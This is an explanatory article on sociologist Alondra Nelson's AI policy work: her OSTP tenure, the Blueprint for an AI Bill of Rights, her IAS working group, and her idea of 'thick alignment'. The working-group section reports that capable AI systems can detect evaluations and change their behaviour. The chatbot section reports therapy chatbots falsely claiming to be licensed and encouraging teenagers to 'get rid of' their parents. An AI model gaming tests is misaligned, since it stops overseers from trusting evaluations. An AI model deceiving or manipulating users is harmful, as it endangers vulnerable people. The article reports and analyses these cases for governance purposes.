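# Alondra Nelson's work on AI policy and governance

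## Nelson's career, government posts and present institutions

Alondra Nelson is an American sociologist of science and technology. She holds the Harold F. Linder chair at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, New Jersey. She was acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for most of 2022. She led the office's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that sets out five principles for software that makes or informs decisions about people.

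In her writing on AI, Nelson repeatedly argues that policy should start from people's rights, that the risks of AI are social as well as technical, and that public governance is part of innovation. She came to the subject through medicine and genetics, and has worked on it mostly in advisory posts, without the power to enforce her recommendations.

### From genetics to AI

Nelson earned a doctorate in American studies at New York University in 2003. She taught at Yale until 2009 and then at Columbia until 2019, when she joined the Institute for Advanced Study. From 2017 to 2021 she also headed the Social Science Research Council, a non-profit that supports social research.

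Nelson's early essay "Future Texts" (2002), which bears directly on her later AI work, criticised the phrase "digital divide", then a common name for the gap between people with and without access to computers. She returned to this criticism in a podcast with the Oxford researcher Caroline Green, *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (2026). She said that talk of haves and have-nots had become almost a self-fulfilling prophecy and encouraged people to treat access to machines as the cure for inequality. She also said that researchers showed too little curiosity about people who turn a technology down, or who use some tools and not others, and who can explain their reasons.

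Nelson illustrates "sociotechnical" thinking with an example from New Orleans, where well-meaning outsiders brought laptops and iPads into classrooms after Hurricane Katrina. In her telling, the pupils concluded that nobody cared enough about them to send teachers. Checking the hardware and software, which may have worked flawlessly, would miss this. Sociotechnical thinking treats the laptops, the missing teachers, the people who chose to buy laptops instead of hiring teachers, and the pupils' own sense of what they deserve as parts of a single system, and asks whether that system educates anyone. Nelson attributes the story to qualitative research but names no study, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence about laptops. She also allows that technology can sometimes help with a social problem.

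Nelson took the same approach to medicine in two of her books. *Body and Soul* (2011) is a history of the Black Panther Party's health activism, which included free clinics and screening for sickle cell anaemia, an inherited blood disease. *The Social Life of DNA* (2016) is about how people use genetic ancestry testing outside the laboratory, in family history and in campaigns for reparations for slavery. Nelson told Green that to write about sickle cell disease she had to learn the genetics and the history of the technology, as well as what was happening in the communities concerned. She says this research on human genetics led her to big data and then to AI.

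In 2016 Nelson began a book on science policy under President Obama, whose administration had launched a project, now named All of Us, to place the DNA of a million Americans in a research database. Officials had given ethical research practice a prominent place in the plan. In *Lead with Your Heart* (2024), an interview with the sociologist Amin Ghaziani, Nelson recalled taking this as a sign that policymakers had been reading social scientists' work on the implications of science.

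In its profile *Alondra Nelson*, the Institute summarizes the general argument of her scholarship as being that institutions shape science and technology, which do not act on society from outside, so social science can explain them and public authorities can hold them accountable. The claim about public authorities is more contestable, because a reader could accept that institutions shape AI and still doubt that governments are competent to steer it.

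### What OSTP can and cannot do

Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the White House's previous arrangements for science advice. Under the U.S. Code's *Director; Associate Directors* and the section after it, the director's primary function is to advise the president. The director also evaluates the federal research effort, advises on research budgets and helps the president coordinate the agencies' research programmes. None of these duties gives the director power to write rules for companies, inspect their products or fine them.

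The office's limited leverage lies inside government. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023), a Congressional Research Service report, describes how that leverage works in the yearly budget. OSTP and the White House budget office set joint research priorities in a memorandum. Agencies use the memorandum when drafting their budgets, OSTP helps review the drafts, and the president, the budget director and the cabinet make the final choices. OSTP staff also chair or co-chair most of the committees through which agencies coordinate their science policy. The office is small, with $7.96 million from Congress for the 2023 fiscal year, and relies heavily on fellows and on staff lent by other agencies. A staff list from October 2022 had 136 names, while the office itself had an estimated 33 full-time posts that year.

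A White House policy document binds no company, because a private firm's legal duties in the United States come from statutes, agency regulations issued under them, and courts. A president can order federal agencies to change their own conduct, including what they buy, and such an order can affect firms that sell to the government. A paper from the president's science advisers creates no offence and gives nobody a right to sue. The Congressional Research Service treats the Blueprint as a "general policy framework" meant to help agencies align their policies with the president's priorities. Nelson told Green that people in AI policy had already said everything in it, and that it mattered because the White House said it.

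### At the White House, 2021 to 2023

Sociologists do not usually work at OSTP, but Nelson had met a network of science policymakers during three years of interviews for the Obama book. Some of them joined the 2020 Biden campaign and invited her onto its science policy committee, part of a domestic policy operation of about 5,000 people. After the election, the transition team asked whether she would interview for a deputy directorship. She told Ghaziani that she agreed partly because, as an ethnographer, she expected the interviews to yield "a bonanza of fieldnotes". She attributes her appointment to her contacts and to the pandemic, when public mistrust of vaccines and government had made social science look useful to an incoming administration.

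President Biden announced Nelson's appointment as deputy director for science and society in January 2021. The post had traditionally been deputy director for science, but the new administration renamed it and built a new team around it. A year later the director, the geneticist Eric Lander, resigned after reports that he had been verbally abusive to staff. Nelson served as acting director from 18 February to 3 October 2022, when Arati Prabhakar, whom the Senate had confirmed in September, took over.

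As acting director, Nelson had a narrower role than Lander, who was both director of the office and the president's science adviser, a separate position that can bring closer access to the president. Francis Collins, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, took on the adviser's role while Nelson ran the office. Her acting term ended on 3 October 2022, and she was a deputy again when OSTP published the Blueprint the next day.

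AI was only one part of the job. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Alondra Nelson to Conclude Distinguished Term at White House* lists several other pieces of work from her time at OSTP:

- In August 2022 the office told federal agencies to make the research they fund free to read as soon as it appears.
- Nelson oversaw a task force on scientific integrity, which reviewed how agencies protect research from improper political interference.
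- She led an effort to remove barriers that keep people out of science, engineering and medicine. One question, as she described it to Ghaziani, was how to design fellowships that researchers with caring duties can actually use.

Nelson also co-chaired the steering council for the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor manufacturing. Her co-chairs were Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Brian Deese, the president's chief economic aide.

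Nelson left OSTP on 10 February 2023, at the end of a two-year leave from the Institute. Thomas (2023), in *Alondra Nelson Leaving OSTP*, credited her with working to rebuild the office's culture after Lander and noted how many senior posts were still empty. One was chief technology officer, which had been vacant since the administration began. The chief technology officer's team included the office that coordinated federal work on AI, so the White House had been making AI policy without the official meant to lead it.

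### The lab and its working group

At the Institute, Nelson founded and directs the Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab. The lab currently studies the economics and politics of the AI industry, how a democracy should govern scientific research, and how the effects of many separate algorithms add up in people's lives. With the journalist Julia Angwin, Nelson also ran the AI Democracy Projects, which tested how leading AI models answered questions about elections. They published the results in February 2024, advising voters in the headline not to trust AI for election information. In October, the projects reported failures on election questions in Spanish.

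The lab's money comes from foundations. The Institute for Advanced Study's *ST&SV Lab* lists the Sloan, Ford and MacArthur foundations and the Omidyar Network among the lab's funders, but no AI company. Nelson's work does have some links to technology fortunes. The Omidyar Network is the philanthropy of eBay's founder, and in 2026 Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made Nelson a senior fellow of its AI programme.

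Nelson has given collective policy advice mainly through the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, which the Institute for Advanced Study convenes. The Institute's *AI Policy and Governance Working Group* lists 37 members, including Nelson, all taking part in a personal capacity. The group unusually brings together Dan Hendrycks and Jaan Tallinn, who are prominent in warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Solon Barocas, who became known for studying bias and accountability in existing systems. Other members include Deep Ganguli and Samuel R. Bowman, who work at Anthropic, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Blueprint at OSTP. The members share the broad position that present harms and neglected future risks both need urgent attention.

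The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's first submission was much more specific. On 12 June 2023 the group answered a request for comment from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the US Commerce Department that advises on telecommunications and internet policy. *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* proposed what the group called sociotechnical accountability mechanisms, built on three things.

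The first was evaluating, before and after release, what a system can do, how reliably it behaves under bad conditions and how it affects people. The members admitted that evaluations could not yet give credible assurance in many settings, in part because highly capable systems were increasingly able to detect what an evaluator was testing and adjust their behaviour. On their view, more testing would not be enough without better methods.

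The group also asked the government to require that evaluators get technical access to the parts of AI systems used in high-stakes areas, and to scrutinize the "no audit" clauses in companies' terms of use. It suggested a narrow legal "safe harbor" to protect researchers who audit systems in good faith from retaliation, and a board to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of public companies.

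Under the third heading, disclosure, the members wanted common documentation standards, published evaluation results and incident databases. They also urged the government to hire more people with expertise in both computing and social science, under the slogan "People are policy".

The comment's effect is hard to judge. The NTIA received roughly 1,447 comments in that round, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023), and other respondents could have made similar points.

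The group then sent a paper on global AI governance to the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy on 30 September 2023. The following month, the Secretary-General appointed Nelson to the UN's advisory body on AI. In March 2024, the group wrote to the NTIA again, about open foundation models, which are large general-purpose models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nelson has been a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report since 2024.

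### Leaving the National Science Board

In October 2024 President Biden appointed Nelson to the National Science Board. The board sets policy and approves the budget for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major federal funder of research, and advises the president and Congress. Nelson resigned from the board on 13 May 2025, less than four months into President Trump's second term, and on the same day left a council of scholars that advised the Library of Congress. In *NSF board member resigns, saying Trump's policies have harmed the agency*, Mervis (2025) called her resignation from the board unprecedented.

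Nelson gave her reasons in *Why I'm Resigning* (2025), an essay for *Time*. In April the board had issued a statement on the NSF director's departure without telling all its members. At the board's May meeting, NSF staff said that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, could approve or reject grant applications that subject experts had already vetted. A DOGE representative watched the closed session. At the Library, the White House had just dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, by email. Two days later it dismissed the head of the Copyright Office, which had just released a report on generative AI and copyright.

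Nelson argued that an advisory body can keep its legal form after it has lost its function. Members may still speak freely, but this matters little if officials veto grants and reorganise the agency whatever the members say, and members who stay lend the process a legitimacy it no longer has. She drew on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between two responses to a failing institution, "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (speaking up), and presented a public resignation as both. She did not condemn colleagues who stayed, and acknowledged the value of bearing witness and working for reform from within.

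In April 2026 the administration dismissed all 22 remaining members of the National Science Board. The dismissals support Nelson's judgement that the board's independence was fragile, though they don't settle whether members did more good by leaving or by staying until they lost their seats. Some people reject the premise that the board should be independent. One person quoted in The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026) reasoned that the government makes the decisions because the money comes from the government. Vergano (2026) reported that scientists organising an open letter against the dismissals worried that the administration would fill the empty seats with industry figures who put their own firms' agendas ahead of basic science.

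In November 2025, Zohran Mamdani, the mayor-elect of New York City, appointed Nelson to his transition committee to advise on technology policy.

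## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights: rights as the basis of AI policy

Nelson's best-known work in government began with an article published in *WIRED* on 8 October 2021. Lander and Nelson (2021) argued in *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* that Americans had adopted the original Bill of Rights to guard against a powerful new government and now needed another to guard against powerful technologies. They suggested four rights: to know when and how AI influences a decision affecting your civil rights, to be free of AI that nobody has carefully audited, to be free of pervasive or discriminatory surveillance, and to have recourse when an algorithm harms you.

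They also suggested ways to enforce these rights. The federal government could refuse to buy products that failed to respect them or require its contractors to respect them, and new laws could fill the gaps. TechTarget (2021) reported that Lander expected the bill of rights to become a basis for regulation and legislation.

### How OSTP wrote it

The article gave readers a White House email address. Nelson recalled in her conversation with Green that fewer messages arrived than the team had expected, perhaps because of the spam filter. OSTP also held online roundtables, led by civil society groups, on subjects such as privacy and healthcare. Every member of Nelson's team kept two hours free each Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked, and the callers included companies, academics, rabbis and high-school students.

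Nelson signed the launch announcement with Sorelle Friedler, OSTP's assistant director for data and democracy, and Ami Fields-Meyer, chief of staff of Nelson's division. They wrote that the office had heard from hundreds of people and that nearly all of them wanted clear federal leadership. Those people had chosen to take part, so their views are weak evidence of what the wider public wanted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in its *Letter to Director Prabhakar, OSTP* (2022) that OSTP's only formal request for information had dealt with biometrics, such as facial recognition, and not with AI in general.

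Nelson wanted people who knew nothing about AI to be able to read the Blueprint. She thought officials had lost public trust by explaining the Covid vaccines in experts' language. The Blueprint therefore avoids jargon and addresses the reader as "you".

The Blueprint came out on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its examples come from an earlier generation of software, including a model that hundreds of hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer had claimed and wore staff out with false alarms.

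### What counts as an automated system

The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) applies to automated systems that could "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. Almost any software counts as an automated system if it makes or aids decisions, collects data or otherwise interacts with people. The definition leaves out only "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage.

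The Blueprint applies only to automated systems that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. "Rights" covers civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. "Opportunities" includes education, housing, credit and jobs, and "critical resources or services" includes healthcare, financial services and government benefits. Under the Blueprint, safeguards should be proportionate to the harm, or risk of harm, in each case.

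### One hiring tool under the five principles

Suppose a software company trains a program on records of past hires. A retailer buys the program to score job applications, and its recruiters read only the top-scoring fifth. The Blueprint includes employment in its list of opportunities, so the tool is in scope, as it would be even if it were a spreadsheet formula. The Blueprint often addresses "designers, developers, and deployers" together, so how the company and the retailer would divide the work of following it is partly a matter of interpretation.

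Under the principle of safe and effective systems, the company would consult job-seekers, recruiters and employment specialists while developing the tool. Before release, it would test whether high scorers do the job better. An independent evaluator would check the results, and the company would publish them where possible. The retailer would keep monitoring the tool in use, since a program that works for warehouse jobs may fail for managers. If the scores did not predict job performance, both firms should be prepared to drop the tool, because the Blueprint explicitly includes the option of withdrawing a system or never deploying it.

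Algorithmic discrimination means "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people because of race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected characteristic. A program trained on data from a mostly male workforce may mark women down even if it is not given applicants' sex, because details such as a career break can indicate it indirectly. The company would look for such proxies, train on representative data, make the tool accessible to disabled applicants and compare results between groups. The retailer would repeat the comparison on its own applicants. If the tool passed 30% of men and 15% of women, the firms would have to find out why. The gap alone would not prove discrimination, because the definition covers only unjustified differences.

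The data privacy principle would limit both firms to data strictly necessary for hiring. The company would struggle to justify collecting applicants' social media posts in case they improved the scores, and the retailer should not reuse applications to monitor the people it hires. Applicants' consent would do little to justify exceeding these limits, because the Blueprint accepts consent only where people can give it meaningfully, and someone who needs a job cannot easily refuse.

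Protecting privacy can also conflict with checking for discrimination. To find out whether the tool disadvantages disabled applicants, the company needs data on disability, which the Blueprint classes as sensitive. The White House describes the principles as overlapping protections and doesn't rank them, so companies would have to work out the compromise themselves.

Notice and explanation would mean telling applicants that software had scored them, who was responsible for it and why they got their result, even if a recruiter also helped decide. The company would have to build a tool that can give the true reason, and the retailer would have to pass that reason on in plain language. "You don't have the forklift licence this job requires" would be enough, but "You were not a strong match" wouldn't explain the result.

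The last principle is human alternatives, consideration and fallback. Applicants could ask for a person instead of the software "where appropriate", and could appeal to someone who could correct a mistake quickly. The retailer would have to employ and train enough people to do this. The Blueprint treats employment as a sensitive area, in which a human should consider adverse decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the retailer's plan to leave four-fifths of the applications unread. Having people review those rejections would cost the retailer much of the saving that made the tool attractive.

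### Why start from rights

OSTP said it set the scope by effects on people because technical definitions of AI go out of date as the technology changes, and because simpler tools can do the same damage. A crude formula can harm an applicant in the same way as a neural network, but a rule about neural networks would not help the applicant harmed by the formula.

Nelson told Green that policymakers should start with the outcome they want, such as a system that is safe and works, and reason backwards to the policy and engineering it needs. She also makes the political argument that people who know what they are owed can ask for it without understanding the software. The launch announcement suggests that parents use the Blueprint as a set of questions for school administrators, and that workers use it to argue for better conditions. Nelson calls the document "civic infrastructure" for this reason.

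Other AI policies, such as the European Union's AI Act, start from risk. The Act sorts systems by the harm they could do and puts heavier duties on the more dangerous ones. *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) sets out the case for both risk-based and rights-based regulation. Regulators who start from risk can focus their limited attention where the danger is greatest, and can accept some harm in return for wider benefits. A rights-based approach gives everyone the same minimum protection. The difference matters when a generally good hiring tool rejects an applicant by mistake, because better hiring on average does not address that applicant's complaint.

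Mulligan, who worked at OSTP in 2023 and 2024, and Bamberger think it is a mistake to treat rights and risk as alternative bases for policy. A risk assessment cannot determine which values deserve protection, and rights can conflict, so somebody with democratic authority has to make those choices. The Blueprint already combines the two approaches, since a system's effects on rights determine whether it is covered and the size of the risk determines how much protection is needed.

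A rights-based approach works best when software helps make a decision about an identifiable person whose claim the law already recognises. It gives less guidance about dangers that don't involve a decision about a particular person. In *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson*, Nelson (2023) described the Blueprint as dealing with "one critical category of risks", the threats to people's rights, and did not present it as a complete account of AI policy.

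### The objections

Critics immediately complained that the Blueprint had no force. The White House's own disclaimer states that the document is not government policy. Hine and Floridi (2023), in *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the Blueprint a promising start but objected to its name, because a bill of rights must by definition be enforceable. They expected private companies to ignore it unless legislation followed, and noted that two federal departments had not produced reports promised for 2022. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House’s blueprint* added that companies are poorly suited to regulate themselves because they generally profit from AI's opacity.

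According to TechTarget, Friedler replied that the safeguards were technically achievable and that the White House's influence would help turn principles into practice. OSTP also had no power to issue binding rules. Neither point justifies calling the document a bill of rights, because the retailer in the example could have ignored all five principles wherever existing law did not already require the same thing. OSTP also took no position on any bill then before Congress, although as an advisory office it could have offered advice.

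Critics also objected to the Blueprint's treatment of law enforcement and national security. Under its disclaimer, the principles do not limit any lawful law enforcement, national security or intelligence activity. Police may withhold notice to protect their sources, and national security work is subject to "alternative, compatible safeguards". ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the principles but wanted "no loopholes or carve-outs", according to The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*. In Brookings' *The AI Bill of Rights makes uneven progress on algorithmic protections*, Alex Engler judged that most uses of AI in law enforcement had received too little attention. Hine and Floridi noted that the Blueprint banned no applications, unlike the draft EU law, and feared that its loose wording left room for mass surveillance.

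The White House answered in the disclaimer itself that agencies remain subject to the courts, to privacy and civil liberties oversight, and to existing policies such as the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI. This is the weakest of the replies, because the disclaimer allows exceptions to the principles in some areas, including policing, and Nelson and her co-signatories dedicated the Blueprint to, among others, "the fathers wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition technology".

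The dispute over definitions began in January 2023, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was about to publish its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, ordered by Congress, to identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. Frank Lucas and James Comer, the Republican chairs of two House committees, wrote to OSTP that the Blueprint was sending "conflicting messages" about federal policy. FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe ‘conflicting definitions’ in NIST AI framework* compares the two definitions. NIST's covers engineered or machine-based systems that produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, while the Blueprint's covers nearly any computation that affects people.

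OSTP's new director, Arati Prabhakar, replied that the Blueprint does not define AI and deliberately covers the broader set of automated systems, according to FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin*. Nelson called the two documents "complementary frameworks" and said that NIST had helped with the Blueprint. They were right that the documents don't contradict each other. But the definition is very broad, and Hine and Floridi thought it would describe almost any system a user interacts with, so the Blueprint's scope depends on what "meaningful" means. It clearly covers a spreadsheet that ranks applicants, but may or may not cover a calendar program that decides which applicants get the early interview slots.

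That doubt is acceptable in a guide for the public, but a company facing fines needs a clear definition. Nicole Foster, who worked on AI policy at Amazon's cloud business, told FedScoop that the definition matters once it creates binding duties or liability. An unnamed expert in the same article complained that the Blueprint does not distinguish the firms that create AI systems from those that deploy them. That criticism is fair because, if the hiring tool discriminated, the Blueprint would not settle whether the software company or the retailer should be held responsible.

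Industry also worried that the Blueprint would hold back innovation. The Chamber of Commerce made the most specific argument, that giving journalists and outside auditors "unfiltered access" to AI systems was pointless without agreed standards for auditing them. Its concern about the state of auditing had some basis, since Nelson's own working group conceded in 2023 that evaluations often could not give credible assurance. But the lack of standards is a reason to develop them, and outside access is one way to learn what they should contain. Prabhakar replied that the Blueprint combined such access with protection for intellectual property.

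Nelson makes the stronger claim that rules protecting fundamental rights "will spur innovation". Neither she nor the Chamber offered figures for the costs or benefits. The Blueprint isn't binding, so it can't impose much of a burden directly, and the objection is strongest against later laws and rules that copied it.

### What came of it

The best evidence on the Blueprint's first year is unflattering. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint*, searched the public records of all 15 federal departments. Twelve had done work in line with at least one of the principles after October 2022, but only five had mentioned the Blueprint by name. Much of the work also grew out of earlier efforts. The health department, for example, had published an AI strategy in January 2021, partly in response to orders from President Trump's first term. At the launch, the White House's *Biden-Harris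 Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* also presented guidance on disability and hiring algorithms as advancing the Blueprint, although the agencies had issued that guidance five months earlier.

Lage and his co-authors concluded that the effect on departments was "limited to non-existent". Their method could have missed some influence, because officials who follow an advisory paper need not cite it, and the study did not systematically cover independent agencies. The study also dealt mainly with the period before the two federal measures with the clearest links to the Blueprint.

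President Biden signed the first of these, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. The order directed the White House budget office to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, and it explicitly lists some of them as derived from the Blueprint and the NIST framework. Other parts of the order, such as reporting duties for developers of the most powerful models, have no counterpart in the Blueprint.

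The budget office issued the resulting rules in March 2024. As Mulligan and Bamberger describe them, agencies using AI that affected rights had to:

- assess its likely impact and test it in real-world conditions
- look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination
- consult the communities affected
- tell people about the AI and explain adverse decisions
- provide a human appeal and, where practicable, a human alternative.

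The rules covered only the government's own use of AI. A federal agency that used the hiring tool would have had to give applicants most of the protections the Blueprint describes, but the retailer would still have had no new obligations to them.

In the Center for American Progress' *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI*, Nelson said the administration had turned the Blueprint "into a foundation". She had led the drafting and had an interest in saying so, but the wording of Biden's order supports her. In its comments on the draft rules, the Leadership Conference (2023), a civil rights coalition, described the Blueprint more modestly, as one of several measures that the rules continued, along with the NIST framework and an earlier order on racial equity.

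President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and in April the budget office replaced the 2024 rules. The new rules put rights and safety into a single category of "high-impact" AI. They keep testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal, but drop the separate duties to reduce algorithmic discrimination and to offer an opt-out. Much of the substance therefore survived the change of government, but this is weak evidence of the Blueprint's influence, because testing and appeals are ordinary good administration and Trump had issued his own principles for federal AI in 2020.

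Some states did draw openly on the Blueprint. Data & Society's *Impacts of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2023) lists a Connecticut law that set up a working group to assess the Blueprint, a California resolution that endorsed its principles, and an order for California's agencies to build on it when writing guidelines for generative AI. The list also credits the Blueprint with a joint statement by four federal enforcement agencies on discrimination, but Lage and his co-authors could not establish that link.

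Colorado's AI law of May 2024 resembles the Blueprint. It requires developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. It entitles people to notice, reasons for an adverse decision and an appeal, with human review where feasible. Unlike the Blueprint, it gives developers and deployers separate duties, so the software company and the retailer would each know what to do. The shared phrase "algorithmic discrimination" suggests a connection, but legislators could have taken it from elsewhere. A 2023 California bill used it, with a definition adapted from Biden's order on racial equity, and "high-risk" is the EU's term.

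Trump criticised the Colorado law in his December 2025 order against state AI laws. Colorado's legislators had already postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, so no company had to comply for at least two years after it passed.

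## Nelson's account of AI risk, safety and alignment

The Blueprint's first principle calls for safe and effective systems. An evaluator can hold a hiring tool to that principle because the tool has one purpose, but people use the same chatbot to write code, ask about a rash and talk through a divorce. Since leaving the White House, Nelson has written and lectured about what "safe" should mean for a product like that.

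AI safety is the research field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment, one of its main subjects, means making an AI system do what its designers intend, in keeping with human values. These are two separate problems, because engineers could learn to make a system follow instructions perfectly before anyone had settled whose values the instructions should serve. Nelson told Green that safety researchers had developed alignment as a narrow, technical subject that "actually wasn't really about alignment at all".

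### The editorial with Seth Lazar

Nelson made this criticism in July 2023 with Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University. Lazar and Nelson, in *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial for the journal *Science*, argued in roughly five steps:

1. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have spread quickly, and many people worried about them are looking to AI safety for answers.
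2. The big AI companies are reportedly investing heavily in that field while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harms from products already in use.
3. Governments are paying attention too. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models and was planning a safety summit.
4. The technical agenda that dominates AI safety cannot answer some of the critical questions, even as institutions set their research priorities.
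5. Only a sociotechnical approach can therefore truly limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

The argument depends on its fourth step, because the first three, which are about money and attention, would be true even if technical research were enough. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar argues that safety research should consider the risks of AI in the context of the wider systems it is part of. A model that answers medical questions may be safe in a clinic where doctors check its answers but dangerous in one that has dismissed its doctors, and testing the model alone would not reveal the difference.

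Some people in technical safety agree. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, an essay on the safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that judging whether purely technical research will help or hinder human flourishing requires a model of how people will use the results.

The "only" in the fifth step is easy to read too strongly. A sociotechnical approach includes the technology, so the conclusion holds if it means that technical work is necessary but not sufficient. It does not follow that funders should move money from technical research to social research. That depends on what each would achieve with the money, which the five steps don't address.

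### Thin and thick alignment

Nelson calls the alternative "thick alignment." She was using the term by June 2023, according to *2023-06-06 at IAS* (2023), an attendee's notes on a panel at the Institute for Advanced Study. She developed it in a lecture at Oxford that October.

The term comes from Clifford Geertz, the anthropologist who founded the school at the Institute where Nelson now works. Geertz took the idea of "thick description" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose best-known example is a wink. A thin description records that a boy's eyelid closed, while a thick one explains that he was signalling to a friend. An observer can know this only by understanding the boys and their customs.

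Thin alignment likewise looks at a model's behaviour. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* describes it as the difficult and important technical work of encoding values into AI, but Nelson called the alignment approach "much too narrow a response to the challenges that we face with AI". Thick alignment would describe an AI system in context, including its use cases, the incentives and power around it, and what it means to people.

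Nelson adds in her definition that such studies "both reflect and constitute human values". People work out part of what they value while arguing about what a machine should do, rather than starting with a complete list for engineers to copy into it. Nelson therefore wants the people a system affects to take part in the argument.

### Chatbots as companions and therapists

Nelson's main example is the chatbot that people use for company or therapy. In *An ELSI for AI*, Nelson (2025) called the summer of 2025 AI's "cruel summer" and listed several cases. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. A psychiatrist had found therapy chatbots that falsely claimed to be licensed and encouraged troubled teenagers to "get rid of" their parents. Nelson acknowledged that nobody has comprehensive data on how often AI fails, so the cases show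 that such harm can happen but not how common it is.

In a narrow test of a companion chatbot, testers might send several hundred messages that mention self-harm, count how often the chatbot refuses to help and suggests a crisis line, and pass it if it does so 99% of the time. Nelson thinks the chatbots in these cases had probably gone through some bare minimum of safety testing, in a hurry, because their makers were racing competitors. But a lonely person may talk to a companion every night for months, which a test of single messages does not replicate.

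Nelson regards turning to a chatbot for comfort as a natural thing to do, which a company should expect. She gives no checklist, but the four parts of context in her definition suggest questions to ask before release:

- **Use cases:** Who will talk to it late at night, and does it still respond safely after a thousand messages?
- **Incentives:** Does the company earn more when a lonely user stays online for longer?
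- **Power:** Can a teenager or a parent get a human at the company to step in?
- **Meaning:** Does the user think of the chatbot as a program, a friend or a qualified therapist?

Engineers could not answer all of these questions. Teenagers, parents, therapists and social scientists would have to help, early in development and again as people found new uses for the product.

Some answers would lead back to technical work. If the danger lies in long conversations, for example, engineers can test the chatbot with a simulated user whose mood worsens over several weeks. No test could settle other questions, such as whether a company should sell artificial companions to children at all. Nelson doesn't claim that thick alignment would prevent every harm, but she told Green that society would at least have thought about the problem beforehand.

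### An ELSI programme for AI

Nelson proposes getting such thinking done early, and paying for it, by copying ELSI, the research on ethical, legal and social implications that began with the Human Genome Project. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) recounts its history. In October 1988 James Watson, who led the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of its budget would pay for research on its effects on society. The share started at 3% and reached 5% in 1991, and in 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum. The Department of Energy, the project's other main American agency, set aside 3%.

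Academics did most of the work, funded by competitive grants. A working group of experts in law, ethics, genetics and medicine steered the programme and set up task forces on privacy and insurance. The NIH programme's budget grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020.

In Making Science Public's *Participation at the core*, Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, lists four things that Nelson would carry over to AI: ethical research built into the science, sustained funding, community engagement and rigorous evidence gathering.

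Nelson cites the case of a Chinese researcher who edited the genes of human embryos as evidence that ELSI worked. She concedes that ELSI did not stop the experiment, but she told Green that after so many years of discussion, the international community could say almost immediately that it was wrong. By contrast, when a young person dies after long conversations with a chatbot, people still argue about whether to blame the chatbot or the child.

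The example is weaker than it looks. Scientists and the public might have condemned the experiment without an ELSI programme, and quick condemnation is a modest result for decades of funding. The researcher also chose to edit the embryos, whereas nobody at a chatbot company set out to harm a teenager, so agreement about blame is harder to reach in the chatbot case, however much discussion comes first.

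ELSI has had better results. Dolan and colleagues credit it with helping to produce the 2008 law against genetic discrimination, and its findings contributed to the evidence in the Supreme Court case that went against gene patents. They also report thirty years of dispute over whether ELSI research has directly affected policy and whether it should. *Invigorating ELSI* (2025), a short survey in *Trends in Genetics*, still describes the programme's policy impact as controversial.

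The programme's independence was a recurring problem. In 1996 the chair of the working group, Lori Andrews, resigned over what she saw as interference by the genome centre. Francis Collins, the centre's director and later President Biden's science adviser, said the group's autonomy had to have limits because it was not a free-standing commission. The other members also resigned after an outside review, and the group's policy role had ended by 1997. Andrews later reported a remark by Watson implying that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done".

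An AI programme would be harder to fund this way. Congress could reserve 5% of the genome budget because the public was paying for the project, but private companies pay for most advanced AI development. Either the government would have to provide new money or the companies would have to fund their own critics. Nelson recognises that genome research was less commercial, and hopes that companies will engage the public for the sake of their reputations.

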